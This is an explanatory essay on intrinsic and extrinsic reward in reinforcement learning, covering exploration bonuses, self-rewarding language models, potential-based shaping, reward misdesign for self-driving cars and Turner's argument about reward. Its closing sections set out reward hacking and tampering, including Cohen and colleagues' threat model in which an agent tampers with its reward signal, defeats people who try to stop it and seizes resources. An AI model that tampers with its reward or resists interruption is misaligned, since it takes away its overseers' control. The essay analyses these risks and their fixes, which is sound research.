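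The penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, because a perfect agent never takes a wrong step. But with the penalty, every network stopped exploring and wandered among known safe squares. Adding either the E3B or the NovelD bonus ended this for RetNet, though the E3B bonus was 2.6 times as large as the penalty and the NovelD bonus only 0.3 times as large. The bonus therefore doesn't seem to work by outweighing the penalty.

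How much an agent benefits from exploring depends on its memory. When the only other reward was for reaching the goal, E3B's intrinsic reward raised the success rate of GatedDeltaNet from 0.17 to 0.63, but that of the older LSTM only from 0.14 to 0.17. The network without memory visited more squares but could not remember them, and its success rate fell from 0.06 to 0.00.

The order changes when there is little to remember. In a second task, the agent has to look at an object near the start and later turn towards a matching one. An LSTM did no better than chance without a bonus (0.50) and almost always succeeded with E3B (0.98), because the bonus made it look at the object and it had only one fact to remember. In a third task, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and repeats them backwards. Exploring doesn't reveal anything more, and no bonus changed the success rate by more than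 0.08. Malegaonkar and colleagues used small discrete tasks and one learning algorithm, so these patterns may not hold for robots or large games.

### Language models that reward themselves

Training a language model to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning usually requires someone to supply the right answers. In 2025 several groups tried to train without them by computing the reward from the model itself. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) had the model answer each problem many times and gave a reward of 1 to every attempt that matched the most common answer. This roughly tripled the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 AIME.

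Training a model on its own votes makes it more consistent, which helps when it is right more often than not. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 60 problems out of 100, and 40% of the time on the other 40, where it otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 52%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the first 60 problems right and the rest wrong, for an accuracy of 60%. Zuo and colleagues report gains beyond what the original model's majority votes would have scored, so training on some problems probably helped with others.

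*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao et al., 2025) used the model's confidence as the reward instead of votes. The reward is higher when the model's probabilities for the next token are further from equal. With two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, while 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.02. The method matched training with correct answers on mathematical tests and transferred better to writing code.

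These rewards are nearly the opposite of curiosity because they favour predictable output. A model can agree with itself perfectly by answering "1" to every question, just as the robot rewarded for accurate predictions can succeed by staring at a blank wall. Shafayat and colleagues found almost exactly this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). Training on majority votes at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, but eventually the model gave the same answer to every question and its accuracy collapsed. *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Zhang and others, reports a similar rise and fall for rewards based on confidence. Accuracy ended below its starting point, and models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little even at first.

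The early gains are also hard to interpret. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 27 when it was rewarded for matching the majority vote and 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. Much of Qwen's improvement must therefore come from behaviors it already had, which almost any training of this kind strengthens. The 2026 experiments with noisy rewards showed the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. A fair test of a self-generated reward therefore has to include models other than Qwen.

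Other groups still use an answer key but add a bonus for exploring, because ordinary training tends to make a model's attempts too alike. In *CDE* (2025), Dai and colleagues reward a model for responses that it gave a low probability, and for cases where several estimates of a response's value disagree. This raised scores on AIME problems by about 3 points. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), Tuyls and colleagues apply a bonus much like E3B to the model's internal representation of its responses. With 80 attempts per problem, their model solved as many of the 2024 AIME problems as a model with ordinary training solved with 256. Both methods still base the main reward on an answer key, so a model can't do well just by giving unusual responses. A model that grades itself lacks this check, so it can keep rewarding itself for wrong answers.

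## Should intrinsic and extrinsic reward be summed or kept apart?

Most agents that learn from both kinds of reward simply add them together:

reward = extrinsic reward + λ × intrinsic reward

The designer chooses the weight λ. Yu and colleagues give a common variant with weights of λ and 1 − λ, which ranks policies the same way when the ratio of the weights is the same. Adding the rewards is convenient because the agent still receives a single number and can use any ordinary learning algorithm. However, the policy that maximizes the sum may do badly at the task.

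### How a bonus can change the best policy

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction next to an alcove with a screen in it. Whenever the robot steps into the alcove, the screen shows a picture it has never seen, and it earns a bonus of 1. Stepping out earns nothing. If the robot instead walks on after its first bonus, it reaches the customer's door nine steps later and earns 10. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, the returns are

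looping for ever: 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

one bonus, then the door: 1 + 0.9⁹ × 10 ≈ 4.87

The robot therefore gets the most reward by looping forever and never delivering the parcel. Without the bonus, the door is worth 3.87 and looping is worth 0.

Any λ below about 0.91 would make the delivery worthwhile again. Moving the door one step closer would too, since the second return would then be 5.30. But the designer can't work out a safe weight without knowing how far away the door is, and a robot usually explores because it hasn't been given that kind of information.

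The screen keeps the bonus from fading. With a bonus based on visit counts, the second visit would earn only 0.71, and the robot would do better to leave after the first. A fading bonus can still distract an agent for a long time, because almost everything is new at the start of training. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) built a small grid with a task reward at the top and dots that moved every episode along the bottom corridor. An agent trained on the sum of the task reward and the RND bonus was drawn to the dots and did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

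### A bonus that cancels out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a famous case of the same problem, in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles. The cyclist received a bonus for moving towards its destination and no penalty for moving away, so each circle added to its total reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. For moving from s to s′, the agent earns the shaping reward

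F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the shaped return is the original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. If episodes end, the designer must give every final state a potential of 0, because otherwise the leftover term would add more to the return for some endings than for others.

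In the robot example, the alcove can be given a potential of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and everywhere else a potential of 0. Stepping in still earns 0.9 × 1.11 = 1. Stepping out now earns −1.11, which is worth exactly −1 after one step of discounting, so each visit earns a total of 0.

| Policy | Task reward only | With the plain bonus | With the shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop for ever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |
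| One visit to the alcove, then the door | 3.87 | 4.87 | 3.87 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus changes the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot safely use one. A designer who does know the environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change to a task's reward that preserves its best policies.

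The shaping reward is most helpful when the potential of each state equals the best return available from it. A step towards the door then earns 0. If the robot steps back from a state where the best return is 3.87 to one where it is 3.49, it immediately loses 0.9 × 3.49 − 3.87 ≈ −0.73, so it can tell good steps from bad ones without looking ahead. But a designer who knew all these returns would already have solved the task. The theorem guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee how soon the agent finds that policy. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) warn that choosing a good potential requires knowledge of the task, and that a bad choice can hold training back.

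### Why shaping wears off

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a shaping reward does the same job as a good first guess. Take one agent that receives the shaping reward and starts with value estimates of 0. Take a second that receives no shaping reward but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. Given the same experience, both agents make the same updates. Let Q(s, a) be the first agent's estimate for action a in state s. The error that it corrects after a step is

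r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Moving the potentials next to the estimates gives

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is also the second agent's error, because its estimates are always higher than the first agent's by Φ(s), the potential of the state. If the agents choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, they also behave alike, because the extra Φ(s) is the same for every action. So shaping is another way to follow Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value function.

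Singh and colleagues consider this a limitation, because experience gradually overwrites an initial guess. In their experiment with boxes that stayed empty for half of the agent's life, a shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect had lasted until the food arrived. Shaping also cannot produce a lasting change in behaviour, which their worm-eating agent needed.

### Shaping over what the agent knows

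A potential that depends only on the state can't express novelty, because whether a corridor is new depends on where the agent has been. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history h:

F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

where h′ is the history one step later. Suppose φ counts the rooms the robot has visited, γ = 0.9, and it has visited three. Entering a fourth earns 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6, while returning to an old one earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. The robot still gains by choosing the new room, but over its whole life the potentials cancel as before.

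The name comes from the Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP, in which the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It assigns a probability to each possible environment and updates those probabilities as it learns, so a state consists of where the agent is and what it has experienced. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best way of exploring and learning if and only if it has the form above.

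They tested this on a system that learns how to learn. It trained agents to play a game with two levers, one of which paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. The agents had ten pulls and were not told which lever was which. At first they switched levers too often. Adding a potential equal to the number of times they had pulled the first lever to pay out taught them to stick with one lever sooner, and they still ended up with the best strategy. When the same number was added as an ordinary bonus, they became too reluctant to switch. If the bad lever paid out first, they earned more, counting the bonus, by continuing to pull it, whatever it paid afterwards.

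Most agents learn one policy over many episodes rather than learning how to learn. For them, a potential that depends on the history of those episodes could still favour the wrong policy within one of them. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a potential is safe in the long run in this setting if it is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must eventually stop rising by any noticeable amount, after which it can barely affect which policy looks best.

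In one experiment, an agent had 100 levers, and only one gave a reward. The agent also received a bonus whose potential was the number of different levers it had tried. With γ = 0.9, once the agent has tried them all, the bonus is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 for every pull, so it no longer affects which lever the agent chooses. The agent explored more than it did without a bonus and then settled on the right lever. An agent rewarded for varying its recent pulls kept leaving the right lever to collect more of its bonus.

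An intrinsic reward can be made safe from exploitation without speeding up learning, as the Mountain Car task shows. A car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other, and it receives a reward of -1 per step until it reaches the flag. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the flag and collect the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the flag but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward each time it rolled back. The car learned faster when the potential was a smoothed version of the greatest distance it had reached so far, which doesn't decrease when the car rolls back.

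Lidayan and colleagues credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with an earlier extension of the theorem to potentials that change over time, but note that its proof leaves out tasks with episodes. Forbes and others (2024) handled these tasks by cancelling all the bonuses at the last step of each episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is wrong for information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

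### Separate values, separate policies

A designer can keep the bonus apart from the task reward instead of making it harmless. Burda and colleagues partly did this with their RND agent, which learned one value function for the game's points and another for the bonus. They used a discount factor of 0.999 for points and 0.99 for novelty, so the agent looked roughly 1,000 steps ahead for points but only 100 for novelty. The return from points stopped when the game ended, but the return from novelty carried on into the next game, because a room the agent has discovered is still familiar after the agent dies. But the agent added the two values to choose its actions. Pitis's example of a procrastinator who puts off work every day shows that adding returns with different discounts can produce inconsistent plans.

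A further step is to separate the policies, so that one explores and collects experience while another learns from that experience to maximise task reward alone. After training, the designer can keep the second policy and discard the first. However, the exploring policy may rarely collect the experience the task policy needs. Schäfer and others tried to prevent this by penalising the two policies for behaving too differently. Sutton's reward-respecting subtasks also keep bonuses out of the main return, but they are meant to build skills for planning, not to explore.

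The designer can also lower λ on a schedule so that the bonus fades. The robot at the alcove would start for the door once λ fell below 0.91, if it had already discovered the door. If the bonus faded before that discovery, the robot might never look for a door.

### Making the task a constraint

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), adjusts the balance between extrinsic and intrinsic reward according to results. It maximises their sum on the condition that the agent earns as much extrinsic reward as it could have earned by ignoring intrinsic reward. Singh and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Uchibe and Doya that also treated extrinsic reward as a constraint, with intrinsic reward as the objective.

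Nobody knows in advance how much task reward is possible, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The main policy learns from

(1 + α) × extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

After each round of training, α changes in proportion to the gap in task reward between the two policies, rising if the main policy is behind and falling if that policy is ahead.

At the alcove, the main policy starts with α = 0 and loops, earning no task reward, while the second policy earns 3.87 by going to the door. If α rises by 0.01 for each point of the gap in task reward between them, it reaches about 0.12 after three rounds. The door is then worth 1 + 1.12 × 3.87 ≈ 5.3, slightly more than looping, so the robot makes the delivery. But this works only if the second policy has found the door. If neither policy has, there is no gap and α doesn't change.

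On 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that one method would outscore another. The probability was 0.49 for RND against task reward alone, so adding the bonus was no better than leaving it out. For EIPO with the same bonus, it was 0.65 against task reward alone and 0.59 against a fading bonus. In most games α rose during training, as it would if agents should explore first and exploit later, but in some it fell, so no fixed schedule would suit both kinds of game. In Carnival, where α fell, the score jumped late in training at the same time as the fall.

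None of the values of λ tried for RND on a selection of games consistently improved it. In James Bond, which researchers regard as easy to explore, a large bonus worked better than a small one.

EIPO's gains came mainly from games where the bonus had hurt performance. On games where RND already beat task reward alone, EIPO's average was only slightly higher than the best version of RND's (436 against 427, relative to an agent without a bonus), and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. A few games in which the agent without a bonus scores almost nothing probably dominate these averages. The method that only kept two policies close together averaged 1.5 on the same games, so having separate policies is not enough. EIPO's advantage was also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with Pathak and colleagues' bonus.

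### Discounting only one of the rewards

Language models offer a different reason to treat two rewards separately. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted models to reach correct answers with less reasoning. They used the reward

γᴷ × (reward for a correct answer) + (reward for correct formatting)

where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning. Ayoub and colleagues call the correctness reward extrinsic and the formatting reward intrinsic, because correctness is the goal and formatting only helps the checking program to find the answer. By Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition both would be extrinsic, since a formatting tag has a fixed meaning and doesn't depend on what the model already knows.

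If only the correctness reward is discounted, with γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.90 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 0.67 after 400, while the reward for good formatting stays the same. Discounting both rewards would also weaken the incentive to format answers properly on long problems.

As with goals in temporal logic, too strong a discount favours speed over success. Suppose a model can be right 70% of the time with 100 tokens or 90% of the time with 400. The short answers have the higher expected reward at γ = 0.999 (0.63 against 0.60), but the long answers have the higher expected reward at γ = 0.9995 (0.74 against 0.67). Ayoub and colleagues proved that, with finitely many policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 always favours the most accurate policies and, among those, the ones that succeed in the fewest steps. In practice, they lowered γ as far as they could without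 reducing training accuracy.

Compared with training without any discount, discounting shortened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average response on a set of school mathematics problems from 218 tokens to 170, and accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the 2025 AIME, Phi-4's responses fell from 1,264 tokens to 800, while its accuracy rose from 14% to 19%. On one set of olympiad problems, its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Because the baseline had no discount, these results support discounting more than they support leaving the formatting reward undiscounted. There is more relevant evidence on the formatting reward from a test in which the discount counted every token in the response. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point because models sometimes left out the tags or shortened long numbers.

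### One agent, one behaviour

Keeping the rewards apart makes it easier to see how well an agent is doing. A designer who recorded only the sum would wrongly choose the looping robot, with a total of 5.26, over the delivering robot, with 4.87. She can avoid this mistake by recording the two rewards separately, even if the agent trains on the sum. Separation also protects the task from a badly chosen weight and allows different discounts for rewards that matter over different lengths of time.

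But an agent can take only one action at a time, so even separate rewards have to be traded off against each other. At the junction, the robot either enters the alcove or walks on, and any rule for choosing between the two sets a trade-off between novelty and delivery. Burda and colleagues' agent makes this trade-off by adding its two values, while a designer with two policies makes it by deciding how often each one acts.

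EIPO puts the task first, but in practice it still weights the two rewards against each other. If the agent met EIPO's condition exactly, its task reward would be fixed at the maximum and the bonus could only break ties between policies that were already perfect at the task, which is a lexicographic ordering. But all the useful exploration happens earlier, while the agent still falls short of the maximum, and during that time α acts as a changing weight.

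The case for keeping intrinsic and extrinsic reward apart is strongest when training ends before the agent starts work, because the designer can then discard the exploring policy. If a robot keeps learning while it delivers parcels, there is never a point at which the designer can do this.

### An agent that needs no bonus

Someone who accepts the reward hypothesis can object both to summing intrinsic and extrinsic reward and to keeping them apart. If the goal is to maximise expected total reward, information is worth exactly as much as it adds to that total, and an agent that calculates this correctly will explore as much as it should without an intrinsic reward.

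For example, suppose an agent plays a game with two levers. The first always pays 0.6. The second pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns these equal probability, so the expected reward from its next pull is 0.5. An agent that maximizes only the expected reward from the next pull always chooses the first lever, and with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

An ideal Bayesian agent, which plans with its future beliefs in mind, tries the second lever once. If the lever pays 1, the agent stays with it for a return of 10. If it pays 0, the agent goes back to the first lever for a return of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The average is

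½ × 10 + ½ × 5.4 = 7.7

The agent gives up 0.1 on its first pull and gains 1.7 overall. It never tries the second lever again after that lever gives a 0, because there is nothing left to learn. It explores only when that is worthwhile, so if γ were below 1/3, it would always pull the first lever.

Lidayan and colleagues' theorem implies that intrinsic reward can't help such an agent. A bonus based on a potential doesn't change which way of exploring is best, and any other bonus risks making the agent explore less well.

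The ideal agent doesn't always discover the best policy, though. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has better food, and going there reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. A patient caterpillar goes to look, but an impatient one stays on the weed for life and may never learn whether the bush was better. Staying is still the right choice given its discount factor. A designer who wants it to look anyway either disagrees with that discount factor or values knowledge for its own sake. In the second case, knowledge is part of the task.

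The greater difficulty is computing what the ideal agent would do. If two levers pay out at random with unknown probabilities, the agent has to plan for every combination of wins and losses it might see on each. For 100 pulls, there are about 4.6 million combinations with two levers and more than 10²² with ten. John Gittins showed that if the levers are independent and the agent discounts future reward at a constant rate, it can calculate a score for each lever separately and pull the one with the highest score.

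Chen and colleagues note that provably optimal methods exist for simple problems like this, where actions don't change the agent's situation, but not for reinforcement learning in general. A robot's actions change where it is and therefore what it can find out next. Even a grid of 40 squares, each either open or blocked, has over a trillion possible layouts, and an ideal agent would need a probability for each before its first step. Someone would also have to choose those probabilities, and an agent that started out certain the door was in the east wing would never look for it in the west.

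A bonus can replace this calculation with less computation, but its correct size depends on more than novelty. When the first lever pays 0.6 and γ = 0.9, an agent that considers only the next pull needs a bonus of more than 0.1 to try the second lever. If the first lever paid 0.9, trying the second would still be barely worthwhile, and the bonus would have to exceed 0.4. If the first lever paid 0.95, the right bonus would be zero. The second lever is equally new in all three cases, so no formula based only on visit counts could give the right bonus in each.

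## Does an agent trained on reward pursue its designer's goal?

Even when some reward would express a designer's goal, her agent can pursue something else. She may write down the wrong reward, or she may write the right one and the agent may learn to do something else that happened to earn reward during training.

### Rewards for driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on training cars by reinforcement learning and examines ten in detail. Its simplest test compares a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crashed car the higher return. This can easily happen when a designer rewards progress. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*,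 Knox gives the example of a car that gets 1 on each of four steps and then −1 for crashing, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0.

One of the two rewards that passed this test came from a 2018 paper by Isele and others on crossing intersections. The car gets −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, and Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds.

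| What the car does | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |
| Waits until the 20-second limit | 100 × −0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |

The order is right, but the sizes imply a surprising attitude to risk. If q is the chance of a crash, driving is at least as good as waiting when

0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q ≥ −1

This holds for any q up to 1.8/10.9 ≈ 0.165, so an agent that maximised this return would set off even if it crashed on about one trip in six. On a crossing about 20 metres long, that is a crash for every 110 metres of driving. The penalty for waiting is part of the problem, since the limit would fall to about one crash in 14 trips if a parked car got 0. With the waiting penalty kept, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 1.8 million to bring the limit down to one crash in a million trips.

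Knox and colleagues also estimated how often American drivers crash. None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less. The estimates also depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. But the gap is so large that better assumptions would probably not close it.

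A designer might defend a small collision penalty by arguing that an untrained agent crashes often, so a large penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or gradually raising the penalty to its true size during training. The learning algorithm can also shrink a large penalty. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 ends up the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

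At least 13 of the 19 publications used rewards that depended on how the car drove as well as on the results. Some penalised changing lanes, although that may be the safest way to pass a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined eight of these 13 publications in detail, and none of the eight separated the hints about how to drive from the reward for driving well.

### Tuning by trial and error

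Most designers write a reward, watch an agent learn from it, and change the reward if they dislike the result. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. The method can reveal mistakes. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how Sony's researchers rewarded a racing agent for its progress around the track. When its opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow the opponent instead of risking a collision to overtake, so the researchers added a reward for passing.

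Booth and colleagues tested how well people choose rewards by giving 30 participants an hour each with a version of Singh's grid, where an agent must drink before it can eat. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. The agent's score was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

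When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right best policy. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so 53% of the participants had failed to express the task. One of them chose these values:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this ranking is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent becomes thirsty after about ten steps on average, so a trip consists of roughly nine steps of walking at 0.3, one of eating at 1, and nine of walking back thirsty at −1, for a total of about −5.3. If the agent stays at the water, it gets 0.3 on most steps.

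Booth and colleagues think this participant's mistake was typical. Most participants (83%) judged how good each condition was by itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, even though the algorithm used the sum of the rewards.

Trial and error also tends to fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With the DDQN algorithm, one abandoned reward scored 138,092, while the reward its designer submitted scored 1,031.

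In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. A reward's success with one agent is therefore poor evidence that it will work for another.

The study used one small grid, and its participants had only an hour. Professional designers have more time, but their tasks are harder, and they seldom have an exact score to check their rewards against.

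### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, so *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward as evidence about the designer's goal. Suppose a designer writes a delivery robot's reward for a building with carpets and tiles, and the robot then moves to one with a pond in the lobby. Many possible goals would have made her reward a sensible choice in the first building, and driving into the pond is harmless under some of them but disastrous under others. A cautious robot that considers all of these goals would drive around the pond. In the food and water task, many participants wrote rewards that were right in the easy layouts but wrong in the hard ones, which supports this approach.

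A designer can also test a reward before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how closely a reward's ranking of lotteries over trips matches a person's. Knox's slides show why lotteries matter. If a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, the three outcomes are in the right order. But a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, which few people would agree with. The measure is unreliable if people state preferences they don't hold.

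### What reward does to a policy

Even a correct reward does not determine what the trained agent will pursue. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that the agent will probably not pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward and leave the task undone rather than complete the task and get no reward.

His argument starts from how learning works. In a simple policy gradient method, the designer's program adjusts the policy's parameters θ after an action a in state s:

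θ ← θ + α × G × (slope of log π(a | s) with respect to θ)

Here α is the step size and G is the return that followed the action. A large return makes that action more likely in similar situations. The return sets the size of the adjustment, but the policy doesn't need to contain any representation of reward. If the designer switched off the reward after training and stopped the adjustments, the policy would behave as before.

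Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because nothing in its training has strengthened plans to get the button pressed. It might even avoid the button if it already aims to clear up rubbish and predicts that rewarding itself for pressing the button would make it stop doing so.

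Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot always puts rubbish away in a blue room, training favours seeking reward no more than seeking blue walls. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people care about many other things.

Some theorems guarantee that an agent will find the policy with the highest return, but they assume that it explores thoroughly. A robot in the real world can't try everything, since some actions would destroy it. Turner therefore thinks the theorems give little reason to expect an agent to discover how to press its own reward button.

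He also claims that reward is better understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour than as a measure of how good outcomes are. This claim is about how reward changes a network, while the reward hypothesis is about whether reward can represent a designer's preferences, so both can be true. A reward may do one of these well and the other badly. For example, Singh's worm-eating agent learned best from a reward that misrepresented its designer's goal.

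### Agents that can predict their reward

In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the post's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the world to plan with. He thinks the main lessons extend further, but says he hasn't analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

Several researchers replied in the comments. Paul Christiano argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will favour the first strategy. The two strategies earn the same only if the reward matches the task perfectly. If a human judge makes predictable mistakes in 20 cases out of 1,000, an agent that always does the task well is rewarded in 980 cases, and one that works out what the judge will approve is rewarded in all 1,000.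 Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about training on human feedback, where such small differences may be present almost everywhere.

Steven Byrnes agreed that the difference matters when other things are equal, but noted that they may not be. Early in training, reward and success at the task may be so closely correlated that the agent learns to pursue the task. If it then becomes capable enough to influence its own training, it could avoid the experiences that would teach it to pursue reward instead. Richard Ngo added that training may stop long before it produces the policy with the highest return.

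Jacob Cannell argued that an agent that can predict how future rewards will change it can presumably predict the rewards too, and will pursue them if it is designed to plan for the highest predicted reward. Turner's argument fits this case least well. Turner replied that an agent could avoid some rewards, as people avoid drugs, because it foresees how they would affect its other aims.

That reply works only if the agent has other aims that affect its choices. A policy trained by the formula above might have such aims, but a planner whose code compares actions by predicted total reward doesn't, unless its designer has added something else. So the dispute depends partly on how engineers build their agents, and partly on how often training rewards behavior that differs from what the task requires.

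### Seizing the source of reward

A delivery robot that receives a reward of 10 for delivering an empty crate is hacking its reward. If it altered the scanner to report a delivery at every step, it would be tampering with its reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an idealised agent with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its own observations with any it chooses. An agent that maximises the reward it receives would use the box, because no task could give it more reward than a signal it sets itself.

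The idealised agent knows what the box does. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent could reach the same point while still learning what its reward depends on. Every reward the robot has received fits two hypotheses. One is that deliveries produce reward, and the other is that only the arrival of the signal counts, whatever causes it. The robot could find out which is true by interfering with the signal once.

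Suppose that delivering normally has a return of 6.2, and that under the second hypothesis the robot can get 10 at every step, for a return of 100. Testing this takes one step, so if the hypothesis is false, the robot's return falls to 0.9 × 6.2 = 5.58. Even if the robot gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1%, a test has an expected return of

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5.58 ≈ 6.52

This is more than 6.2, so an agent that plans to maximise expected return runs the test. The argument depends on several assumptions, any of which might be false:

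| The argument assumes that | It would fail if |
|---|---|
| The agent plans with hypotheses about what produces its reward | Training gave it habits that don't refer to reward |
| It takes seriously the hypothesis that only the signal counts | Its design made that hypothesis extremely improbable (below about 0.7% in the example) |
| It values information and can test the hypothesis cheaply | It looked only one step ahead, or a failed test was costly |
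| Its actions can affect the source of its reward | It could do nothing except choose chess moves |
| It can defeat people who try to stop it | People kept effective control over it |

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that the assumption about actions is false for systems with restricted actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available. The assumption about people is the most speculative, and the argument is alarming only if it holds. Otherwise, a robot that tampers with its scanner is a malfunctioning machine that people can switch off.

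If all the assumptions hold, an agent whose signal is already at the maximum can improve its expected return only by making an interruption less likely. More energy and materials might always reduce that risk slightly. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and his colleagues conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

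Cohen's and Turner's arguments are compatible. Turner doubts that ordinary training produces agents that plan for reward, and Cohen and colleagues describe what a very capable agent would do if it planned for reward. They also discuss ways to avoid the problem, including imitating people and making agents myopic, so that they care only about the near future. A myopic agent has little to gain from taking over its reward, but for the same reason it would never build the quarry that paid off after 200 days.

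### Judging plans by the present reward

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, suggest changing how an agent compares its plans. An ordinary planner predicts the rewards it will receive. Theirs predicts what will happen and then scores those events with the reward function it has now. Suppose the delivery robot could rewrite its function to pay 10 at every step:

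| Plan | Predicted rewards received | Score under the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Rewrite the function, then wander | 100 | −10 |

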